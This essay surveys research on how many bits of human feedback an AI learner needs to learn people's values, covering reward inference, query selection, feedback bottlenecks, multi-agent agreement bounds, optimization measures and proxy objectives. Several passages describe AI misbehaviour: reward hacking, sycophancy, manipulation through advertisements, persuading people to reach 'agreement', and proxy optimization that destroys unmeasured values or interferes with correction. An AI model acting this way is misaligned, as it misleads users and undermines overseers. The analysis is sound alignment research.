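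A calculation that infers an agent's reward from its behaviour may give no sign that the assumed decision model is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by a false model is still well defined but need not equal the agent's own.

Some mistakes are much less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that is wrong only about how random a person is, so the reward it infers is the true one multiplied by a constant. If the person is twice as reliable as the learner assumes, every score is doubled and the order of preferences is still right. The shopper's case is worse because her errors are all in the same direction.

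People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for handling flawed human behaviour assume a fixed policy, and studies a person who is still learning. If someone tries five cafés in a new town, a method that assumes a fixed policy could mistake this exploration for a sign that all five are favourites.

The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's comparisons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the learned reward as

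r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is a feature that raters reward although it has no real bearing on acceptability, and α is the weight on the real thing. In the standard training method, the model's preference for a response grows in proportion to exp(r/λ), and a smaller λ means that training pushes harder towards high rewards. Take two equally acceptable responses, one with the feature (s = 1) and one without (s = 0), and let α be 0.8. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 7. With λ = 0.02, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A modest flaw in the evidence can therefore dominate the behaviour of a system that optimises hard, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only measure their liking for the feature more precisely.

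### Whether there is a fixed target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have an underlying objective for behaviour to reveal. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values as they need them, rather than consulting a stored ranking. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that a person has no fixed rate for trading one against another. A woman who has to choose between a career abroad and looking after a parent at home may have no preference until she works one out, and she might have worked out a different one on another day. A single utility function would rank the two options even though her values do not settle which is better.

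Armstrong accepts much of this. He regards human values as underdefined, often contradictory and open to manipulation, and he worries that asking about a preference can create it. His paper with Mindermann cites evidence that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. If asking the same questions in two different orders leaves a learner equally certain of two different objectives, part of the fall in entropy reflects the questioner's influence on the person.

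Behaviour alone can't show whether a system has discovered what people value or influenced what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like them. Every purchase is consistent with these people being rational and wanting the products, but also with the advertisements getting them to act against what they have always wanted.

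Armstrong responds by proposing to construct a target deliberately. He would start from the small comparisons people make mentally, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, and elicit them with brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. A set procedure would then weigh these comparisons, including people's wishes about what kind of person to be, and combine them into one utility function. He wants a utility function because it is likely to remain stable, not because he thinks people have one. One reader concluded that, once the procedure is chosen, there are no "actual preferences" left to check its result against. Another doubted that any existing method could extend a preference for positive conscious experience to every possible physical system, and Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

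Values can be underdefined in some places and definite in others. Armstrong gives the example of a system that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Nearly everyone would reject that outcome, so any reasonable way of combining their preferences should reject it too. Evidence about people can still rule out the objectives that favour it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ways to represent values that would leave the underdefined questions open, such as giving an outcome a range of scores instead of one number, or ranking only some pairs of outcomes. A learner would then look for a set of acceptable objectives, and narrowing that set to one would add precision that the person's values do not have.

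Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning systems that have a broad role with standards suited to what the systems are for, such as being a good assistant, instead of with individual preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. A system would still need information about the standards, but it could get much of it from what people discuss and write down, without inferring a hidden utility function from their choices.

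## How many human answers are needed

A yes/no answer has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Suppose an objective is a weighted sum of ten features, and each weight has to be right to one part in a hundred. There are 100¹⁰ possible combinations of weights, and singling one out takes 10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66.4 bits. A learner therefore needs at least 67 answers to be sure of finding the right combination, however well it chooses its questions.

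### Answers that may be wrong

If people answer wrongly at random a share p of the time, each answer carries at most 1 − h(p) bits. The term h(p) is the *binary entropy*, which measures the learner's uncertainty about whether a given answer is one of the wrong ones:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Share of wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 66.4 bits |
|---|---|---|
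| None | 1 | 67 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 126 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 239 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 560 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 2,288 |

If someone answers two-option questions correctly only 50% of the time, their answers are no better than random, and no number of them is enough. A learner can get as much information from someone who is wrong nine times in ten as from someone who is right nine times in ten, but only if it reverses the first person's answers. Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which kind of person is answering.

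The table assumes the same error rate for every question, which is optimistic. Under the exponential rule for noisy choices, people make more mistakes when the options are close. Suppose two equally likely objectives remain and disagree about which of two options is better. If the true gap between the options is one point and β is 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time, and the answer provides 0.16 bits. If the gap is a tenth of a point, the person picks the better option only 52.5% of the time, and the answer provides 0.0018 bits, about a ninetieth as much. When a learner has nearly finished, the remaining objectives are similar and tend to disagree mainly about close calls, so the last bits can take far more answers to learn than the first.

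Still, the arithmetic gives a sense of scale. At 0.531 bits per answer, it would take about 8,200 answers to collect 4,358 bits, the length of the program that raised a language model's mathematics score to 72.2%. The 1.6 million bits in the rough estimate for the brain's steering system would take about 3 million answers, or almost three years for one person answering a question every ten seconds, eight hours a day. The 6.2 billion bits of the whole genome would take the same person about 11,000 years. None of these figures is an estimate of what values require, but by comparison a few thousand bits are easy to collect, a few million are a large project, and a few billion are out of reach without some other source.

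Answers with more possible values can carry more information. A ranking of ten responses has 10! possible orders, so it can carry up to 21.8 bits, about as much as 22 perfect comparisons. A written explanation can carry hundreds of bits, but the learner needs to know how the person uses words to interpret it.

### Choosing the next question

Choosing questions well can reduce the number needed by more than improving the accuracy of the answers. Suppose a learner is estimating a single weight between 0 and 1 by questioning a person who never errs. If it always asks whether the weight is above the middle of the remaining interval, seven questions narrow the interval to less than 0.01. If it picks thresholds at random, the remaining interval after n questions has an average width of 2/(n + 2), so reaching an average of 0.01 takes 198 questions. Reaching 0.001 takes 10 questions with the first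 method and 1,998 with the second.

With many weights and noisy answers there is no obvious middle, so the learner needs a way to score possible questions. One is *volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017 to learn reward functions from comparisons. Before the learner rescales its updated probabilities to add up to 1, they add up to P, the overall probability of the answer, so the answer has removed 1 − P. A question's score is the smaller of the amounts its two possible answers would remove, and the learner picks the question with the highest score. The highest possible score is one half, which a question gets when the learner thinks both answers are equally likely.

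Unfortunately, two identical options also earn that score. Every candidate predicts a 50:50 choice between them, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one then returns them to their previous values.

Biyik and colleagues used the expected information gain instead in 2019, which can also be written as

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | v) over the candidates v.

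The second term is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the learner knew the person's values. Subtracting it penalises questions that people find hard. For the first two questions in the table, half of the candidates favour each option.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the person is right 95% of the time | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| Hard: the person is right 60% of the time | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
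| Two identical options | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Volume removal rates the three questions equally, while information gain favours the one the person can answer. But information gain relies on the learner's own model of how often people err. If that model wrongly treats a question as easy for people, the learner will keep asking it and give the replies too much weight.

### Learning from comparisons that are already in a dataset

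Developers often train a reward model on comparisons they have already collected, so the training algorithm can't select comparisons to fill gaps in the data. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved bounds on the error when the objective is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons by noisily rational people, the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, whereas a learner that gets perfect answers and can bisect the range of possible values for each weight needs only one more comparison per weight.

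Jeon and Van Roy derive limits that explain the difference in terms of bits. In their model of yes/no questions, the learner can't adjust its questions to get more informative answers. After k answers, the next one provides between 0.36/(k + 2) and 0.72/(k + 2) bits. The hundredth answer provides at most about 0.007 bits, and gaining one more bit takes roughly four times as many answers. If the true probability of a "yes" is near one half, an estimate of it from 2,500 answers has a standard error of one percentage point.

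The total number of comparisons is also a poor guide to how much can be learned from a dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 comparisons between pairs of travel plans, and the two plans differ in safety in only one comparison out of 1,000. Only 100 comparisons then give evidence about the weight on safety, and the error in that weight will be about √1,000 ≈ 32 times as large as for a feature that differs every time. If the plans never differed in safety, no number of comparisons would be enough to estimate the weight.

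For this reason, the guarantees that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give for the resulting policy require *coverage*, meaning that the compared options must differ in the ways that matter for judging the policy the system should end up with. Ordinary data may not meet this condition for a powerful system, because people have mostly compared ordinary options, while the policy that scores best may involve options that nobody has compared.

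### When a question has a price

Information gain treats all questions as free, and it gives no reason to stop asking and start acting. Jeon and Van Roy study an agent that has to do both. At each step, it either takes one of N actions in the world or asks a person about one of them. Action a produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. Outcome 1 is worth θ to the person and outcome 0 is worth 1 − θ, so the expected reward is

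φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

If φ is 0.9, the action earns 0.74 on average when θ is 0.8 and 0.26 when θ is 0.2. The agent sees the outcomes but never its rewards, so it can learn what the outcomes are worth only by asking the person. It loses one point each time it asks, and the person says "yes" with probability θ. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action.

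Thompson sampling is a popular method for agents that must learn while acting. It takes each action with the probability that this action is the best one, which works well when the agent can see its rewards. Here, however, asking always loses a point, and no ordinary action has a negative expected reward. Asking is therefore never the best action, so an agent using Thompson sampling never asks. Even if it learns φ exactly, its expected reward from every action stays at one half while θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

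Jeon and Van Roy also claim that the agent keeps choosing uniformly at random among the ordinary actions, which is not quite right. Suppose the agent has learned that one action's outcome is a coin flip and that two other actions always produce outcome 1. The first is certain to be worth one half, so it is the best of the three only if both others are worth less, which has a probability of one in four. Thompson sampling would therefore choose it a quarter of the time instead of a third. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion, because all three actions still have the same expected reward.

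Another approach is to gather information for a fixed period and then act on it without asking again, which Jeon and Van Roy compare to training a model on human feedback before releasing it. There is always some chance that the agent settles on the wrong action during that period and then repeats the mistake forever. An agent that keeps asking at regular intervals avoids this, but it adds to its regret by asking questions it no longer needs. In both cases the regret again grows in proportion to T.

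*Information-directed sampling* weighs the two considerations against each other at every step. The agent chooses so as to minimise

(expected regret of this step)² / (information gained in this step).

Suppose that the best action earns 0.8. Early on, the agent expects to earn 0.5 from its favourite action, for a regret of 0.3, and to gain 0.005 bits from seeing the outcome. The ratio is 0.09/0.005 = 18. A question has a regret of 1.8 and provides 0.28 bits, for a ratio of 11.6, so the agent asks. Later, it has found an action with an expected regret of only 0.05, which brings the ratio for acting down to 0.5. Another question would provide perhaps 0.02 bits, for a ratio of 162, so the agent acts. (The full method can also randomise between two choices.)

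Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret of this method is at most √(33 ln 4T) × A^¾ × T^¾, where A is the total number of actions and questions. This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. But with 16 actions and 16 questions, the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret of two points per step until the agent has taken about a billion steps.

The method did much better than that in a simulation with 16 actions and ten random problems. Its regret grew roughly in proportion to √T. Two other agents first explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps, trying each action and question 100 or 500 times, and often still failed to find the best action. The simulation is small, and it assumes a person who has a stable preference about each action and whose answers vary randomly around it. Still, the result suggests that the timing of a learner's questions can matter as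 much as their frequency.

### From values to judgement to feedback

People may also be unable to put all the information they have about their values into an answer. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this limit and derives a minimum error from it. (This is a different Cao from the one who studied identifiability with Cohen and Szpruch.) The model is a chain:

U → H → Y.

U is the target, or what the person truly wants in some context. H is the judgement they form about it, and Y is the feedback they give. The learner sees only Y and the context. The steps from U to H and from H to Y can each lose information about U, but neither can add any (the data processing inequality). So the feedback can't carry more information about the target than the step with the smaller capacity allows. If someone can distinguish 64 versions of what they want (6 bits) but has to press one of four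 buttons (2 bits), the learner gets at most 2 bits. With a hundred buttons it would get at most 6 bits, because the person can distinguish only 64 versions.

The next step is to imagine M equally likely targets, each with an action that suits it. The targets are well separated if the right action has a loss of at most ε and every wrong action has a loss of at least ε + Δ. A learner that can't tell the targets apart will then often choose a wrong action, and *Fano's inequality* gives a lower bound on how often.

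Fano's inequality follows from counting bits. At the start, the learner is log₂ M bits short of knowing the target. After feedback that carries C bits, it is still at least log₂ M − C bits short on average. Now suppose that it guesses, and that its guess is wrong with probability e. Someone could make up the whole shortfall by telling it whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit, and, if it was wrong, which target was the right one, which takes at most log₂ M bits. Therefore

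log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + e log₂ M,

and so e ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. Each wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ, which gives Cao's result for the average loss, or risk:

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M).

With 1,024 targets, feedback with a capacity of four bits and a loss of one for every mistake, the risk is at least 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. A learner can reach this limit. If the person names the right target half of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the feedback carries almost exactly four bits. A learner that always accepts the person's answer will then be wrong half of the time.

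Four bits can also be far less useful. Suppose the person reliably says which of 16 equal groups contains the target. This answer also provides four bits, but it leaves 64 possible targets, so the learner guesses wrong 98% of the time. Here the learner always finds out a little about the target, whereas in the other case it often learns the target exactly. Only exact knowledge is of much use if a near miss is as bad as any other mistake. Fano's inequality gives the same minimum for both cases.

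Reducing the risk to 0.1 requires a capacity of at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits with 1,024 targets, and at least 17 bits with about a million. Cao concludes that systems that must serve many different values need higher-capacity feedback. The bound depends on how much loss a mistake causes. Suppose the targets are the rankings of ten items and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings may differ in only one of the 45 pairs, so ε + Δ is 1/45, and with four bits the formula shows only that the risk is at least 0.017.

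The targets must also be equally likely given everything else the learner knows, because the person has to supply only the information the learner lacks. If a pretrained model has already narrowed 1,024 targets to 32, log₂ M drops from 10 to 5 and the minimum risk from the formula falls to zero.

Cao also derives an upper limit on the risk, using a method called PAC-Bayes. This limit is the loss on the training data plus a penalty that depends on how far training has moved the learner from its starting point. The same capacity C limits the expected size of that move to C per training example, so Cao argues that one number governs both limits. But the penalty can be too large to be useful. If the move were as large as C allows, a capacity of four bits would give a penalty of about 1.18, while the loss can't be higher than 1. Cao doesn't measure any person's capacity, but lists this as a priority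 for future work.

### Whether more labels help

Cao's lower limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so Cao infers that adding labels alone can't overcome it. This is correct in the model because each piece of feedback concerns a new target, and the learner must act on that target after receiving only one. If people's tastes are unrelated, knowing what a thousand of them wanted for dinner doesn't reveal what the next person wants.

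However, much of what developers want to learn stays the same from one label to the next. If a person wants honest answers today, they will probably want them tomorrow. With n separate answers about one target, the total information can be as high as nC, and the minimum risk in the example becomes 1 − (4n + 1)/10. This is 0.5 for one answer and 0.1 for two, and with three or more answers the formula no longer gives a positive minimum. If the person names the right target half of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, ten answers let the learner be right about 99% of the time, because the right target is almost always the only one named more than once.

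Repetition works only if the person judges afresh each time. If they form one mistaken judgement H and report it ten times, the learner becomes very sure of H and no better informed about U. In symbols,

I(U; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ I(U; H),

however large n is. In the example, the learner would still be wrong half of the time after ten answers, or ten thousand.

Asking more people averages out the mistakes that differ between them, but not the mistakes they share. If every rater mistakes long responses for careful ones, adding raters won't correct the error. Collecting a different kind of evidence about the same values could help more. For example, developers could shorten the long responses, give raters time to check the facts or ask them for their reasons, so that the new judgements are prone to different mistakes.

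Cao suggests that once a learner has extracted the useful information, further training fits the quirks of the feedback, and that this would be consistent with *sycophancy*, in which models tell people what they want to hear. The argument about shared mistakes makes this plausible. But the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that developers gain little from more labels of the same kind when the errors in them recur.

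### Agreement among many people and machines

With more than one person and more than one objective, the number of bits also depends on how many parties have to agree about how many things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation that ends when everybody's estimates are close enough. The model has four main quantities:

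- M is the number of tasks, each with its own objective, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy.
- N is the number of agents, both people and AI systems.
- ε is how far apart two agents' estimates may be.
- δ is the acceptable probability that they are further apart than that.

For each task, the world is in one of D states, and the objective gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different private information and may start with different priors. They exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every task and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

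Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any way of conducting the conversation takes at least a constant multiple of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the minimum, doubling the number of agents quadruples it, and tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it.

None of this growth is explosive by itself. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable requires M, the number of objectives, to be enormous, for instance because every state of the world needs its own objective. Thirty yes/no features can describe about a billion states, so one objective per state would mean about a billion objectives.

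The result also requires the tasks to be unrelated. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves it with tasks that do not overlap, so progress on one does not help with another and the bits needed for each add up. Human values are probably related. If a hundred objectives are known weighted averages of the same ten quantities, agents that agree on the ten to within ε also agree on all hundred to within ε. De Font-Reaulx's argument that people's values depend on one another is a reason to expect that fewer bits are needed, though nobody knows how many fewer.

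There is reason to doubt the N² as well. The proof in the 2025 version adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, and ten agents form 45 pairs. But one message broadcast to everyone can serve nine pairs, and counting it once would make the total grow more slowly. Alignment may not require every pair to agree, either. If one person oversees nine AI systems that just have to agree with that person, only nine of the 45 pairs matter.

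The number of states, D, enters under stronger assumptions. Nayebi considers agents that first work out a common prior and then update gradually, so that each bit of a message can change the relative probability of two states by at most a fixed factor. If ν measures how far apart their priors are, the minimum becomes a multiple of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)).

With a billion states and clearly different priors, the agents would have to exchange billions of bits even about one objective. This result also requires their private information to fit together in a particular way, and it covers only conversations with these two stages. It would not apply if the agents could use a compact description of the world instead of reconciling their beliefs state by state.

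On the positive side, Nayebi gives a procedure by which rational agents always reach agreement. The number of messages is at most a constant multiple of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

Nayebi describes the upper and lower limits as closely matching, apart from terms that are polynomial in M, N, ε and δ. With five tasks, three agents, 1,024 states and ε and δ both at 0.1, those terms come to about 2.7 billion, while the rest of the upper limit is about 46,000, ignoring the unknown constants.

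The upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach agreement becomes enormous when agents have limited computing power and estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. In Nayebi's example, two agents start with a common prior, have one task and accept very loose agreement (ε = δ = ½), yet the limit is a number with about 19 trillion digits. This limit applies to one procedure, so it doesn't show that two real agents would need a huge number of steps to agree.

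Nayebi's lower limit for such agents concerns rare events. If two agents' priors differ only about an event with a tiny probability, they may need an enormous number of random samples to come across it, about a million for a one-in-a-million event. Nayebi concludes that no feasible amount of oversight can cover every state of a large world, that some reward hacking is therefore inevitable, and that developers should concentrate on the states where mistakes would do the most harm. If people can think of a rare disaster in advance, they can often ask about it directly, which takes far fewer samples than waiting for it to appear at random.

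The definition of agreement is symmetric. It requires the person's estimate and the system's estimate to end up close together, but either may have moved. A system that talked people into its view would satisfy the definition as well as one that learned theirs. This matters when agreement is used as a model of alignment, because the number of bits needed for agreement is not quite the number that people need to supply about their values.

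### When one side draws finer distinctions

A person and an AI system may also divide up the world differently. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) extends rate-distortion theory to agents with different amounts of memory. An agent with little memory can't tell some histories apart, so it treats them as the same situation. In one simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of histories, compared with 289 for an agent with a single state.

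If the first agent wants the second to act as it would, it has to communicate which of the finer classes they are in. When all the classes are equally common, the minimum rate is

R = log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 ≈ 1.43 bits per step.

Below a certain rate, some situations that call for different actions will look the same to the receiver, and a better code can't fix this. In practice, the classes of situations are seldom equally common. In one test with more structured behaviour, the required rate was up to 19 times lower than the simple count suggested.

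Nixon lists human feedback on AI systems as an application and describes the critical rate as a lower limit on that feedback. Each comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so at 1.43 bits per step, a person would have to give at least 1.43 perfect comparisons per step on average, or about 2.7 if 10% of them were wrong. But the 1.43 figure comes from two artificial agents, and Nixon's experiments cover eight simulated environments. Nixon also calls the applications to alignment qualitative implications, except where they follow directly from a theorem.

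The direction of communication is a more serious problem for using the result to count human answers. In Nixon's human–AI case, the AI is the sender and draws the finer distinctions, and the person is the receiver. The minimum rate therefore applies to an AI that has to make its situation clear to an overseer. If the person is the sender and both see the same history, the AI can already work out which of the person's coarser classes applies, so the formula gives a minimum of zero. But the AI still can't work out from the history alone what the person wants in each class.

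## How much control over outcomes a bit of information gives

A system that has learned what people want still has to bring it about. Researchers use *bits of optimization* to measure how strongly a system selects among outcomes, and bits of information to measure what it knows. In some settings, each bit of information adds at most one bit of optimization, but in others a few bits of information can add an enormous number.

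### Scoring an outcome in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

A system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and one that achieves the best scores 3. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prefer to replace the share of outcomes at least this good with the probability of doing at least this well if the system takes some default action or none. Two bits then means that a result this good had a one in four chance of happening anyway. Picking one of eight outcomes at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a small positive score is not a sign that anything was optimizing.

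Because the measure uses only a ranking, the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Measures that use the size of the differences have other problems. One measures utility relative to the worst outcome, so adding a worse outcome that has no chance of occurring changes the result. Wentworth's version turns a utility function into a probability distribution, but its bits are still units of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel do not find a measure that satisfies them.

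One reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns far more bits to the first. The same reader thought most of the problem was choosing the default probabilities, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Because the measure scores only the result, it is a poor guide to how much the system had to know to achieve it.

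### What observation adds

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller gains by observing the system it controls. They measure control by the fall in the system's entropy, because a controller that reliably brings a system to one state leaves no uncertainty about where it ends up. Let X be the state at the start, X′ the state at the end and C the action the controller takes. A blind controller picks C without any information about X. For a controller that observes,

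H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind controller could produce from any starting distribution. Each observed bit therefore adds at most one bit to the best that blind control can do.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a later, short proof based on conditional probabilities. The controller's observation narrows the range of starting states by I(X; C) bits on average. Once it has chosen an action, the controller is in the position of a blind controller facing that narrower range, so it can remove at most B more bits of uncertainty. Not knowing which action the controller took can only add to an onlooker's uncertainty about the final state, so the total reduction is at most B + I(X; C) bits.

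In their main example, a single bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the bit can't reduce its entropy, just as turning over an unseen coin doesn't make it easier to guess. If the controller sees the bit and flips it only when it is 1, the final state is always 0, so observing one bit removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the reading carries 0.531 bits of information, the final state is wrong 10% of the time, and the entropy falls by 0.531 bits.

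A controller can also waste what it observes. Suppose an object lies at a random distance from a target, and the controller's reading of that distance contains random errors as large, on average, as the distance itself. If both follow a normal distribution, the reading carries half a bit of information about the distance. A controller that moves the object by the full reading leaves it as scattered as before. One that moves it by half the reading lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows. In a chaotic system, a controller may need information just to keep uncertainty about the state from growing. If that uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step.

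The theorem lets us infer less about what a controller observed when blind control is already powerful. If the controller of the single bit also had a reset button that sent either state to 0, blind control could remove the whole bit of entropy. If the bit always ended at 0, the controller might have observed it or simply pressed reset.

None of these bits is about what anyone wants. A controller that flipped the bit whenever it was 0 would always end at 1, with the same fall in entropy. To reach the right state reliably, a controller needs one bit about the system and another about which state is right. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, find a similar result in a more general setting. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who starts with a uniform prior over how the environment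 might work. Seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for a given reward function then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, or 200 bits for 100 states and four actions. This holds for every reward function that isn't constant, so a system can reflect a lot of information about the world and still pursue almost any objective.

### A 50-bit password and a million bits of control

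Wentworth asked the same question about a different quantity, steering capacity. Suppose a system receives a random goal, observes part of its surroundings, and acts. Its steering capacity is the mutual information between goal and outcome under the best way of choosing actions, which measures how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. A system that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes on request has a capacity of ten bits. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could add at most n bits of capacity.

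The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel delivers any million-bit message if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise delivers only zeros. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so the capacity is about a million divided by 2⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Learning the password raises the capacity to a million bits.

The later of the 50 bits add more capacity than the earlier ones, because each bit doubles the chance of guessing the rest and so roughly doubles the capacity. Knowing the first 30 brings the capacity to only about one bit. The last 20 add almost all the rest, including half a million bits from the final one.

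This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the fall in entropy, not steering capacity. The theorem also compares the observing controller with the best a blind controller can do from *any* starting distribution. Suppose the password lets a controller overwrite a million random bits in a vault. In one possible starting distribution, the password is fixed and is the one the blind controller always enters. The blind controller can then remove a million bits of entropy, so B is at least a million, and the theorem allows an observing controller to remove at least a million and fifty. The theorem therefore holds for the vault, but it doesn't show how much learning the password would help a controller that doesn't already have it.

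Some readers thought the counterexample was a cheat, because the password creates no control of its own. Somebody had to build a channel that could carry a million bits and put a lock on it. The world as a whole doesn't seem to work like that, or small secret gestures would have huge effects everywhere. One reader argued that using a password also requires knowing the rules of the system it opens, and that writing out those rules in full takes more bits than the control they give. But rules can often be compressed. Wentworth replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives, takes few bits and has enormous effects.

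A pretrained language model is like this kind of vault, since a short program can unlock abilities that pretraining has already put into the weights. Similarly, a few bits about the world can multiply what a system can do without adding any information about what people want.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a capable system has an incomplete objective. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot changes the world to increase a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only some of these attributes.

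Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The table starts from invented numbers and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

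| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement start so low that small increases in them reduce diversity and well-being only slightly. After the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain, so true utility falls. The proxy keeps improving to the end, when the designers are worse off than if they had never switched the system on.

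The floor at zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unachievable or bad. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually drives true utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

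A case with two attributes, x and y, shows why the condition matters. Suppose x + y can't exceed 0, true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and the robot's proxy is x alone. Utility is −2 at x = y = 0, about −148 once the robot has pushed x to 5 and y to −5, and about −22,000 at 10 and −10. It falls because each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each lost unit of y subtracts more. If true utility were x + y, every gain in x would make up for the loss in y, so utility would stay at 0 however far the robot pushed x, and leaving y out of the proxy would be harmless.

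One remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. In the worst case this also fails, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the designers' best option would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for the ones in the proxy. The designers choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small improvements in the proxy then raise true utility, and the designers choose again before further improvements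 would lower it. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, and then the designers should stop. This method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

Combining the remedies works even better. In each round, the robot trades only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable and keeps the others fixed. Under the model's assumptions, this converges on the best achievable state. Identifying that pair among four attributes takes about 3.6 bits, although the robot also needs to know how to trade one for the other. People supply this information in small amounts as the robot's progress changes what matters most, so they never have to write down the complete objective. However, they must be able to judge each attribute when it becomes the most or least valuable,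 including the ones that were originally too hard to measure.

### Choosing the best of n responses

Developers can use *best-of-n* selection to vary how hard they optimize a language model's answers. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This shifts the distribution of answers away from the model's usual one, and the KL divergence measures the size of this shift.

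The divergence doesn't depend on what the responses are about. Let u be the share of the model's usual responses that score lower than a given one. For a single response, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n, it has the density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (If responses can tie, this is an upper limit.) For n = 16 it is 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure, applied to the reward model's ranking, gives the same selection 4.9 bits on average, but it also gives 1.4 bits to a response that nobody selected.

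A few bits of this kind can be enough to expose a flaw in the reward model. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a trick that the reward model scores above every ordinary response. A trick has a true value of −10. Ordinary responses have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly.

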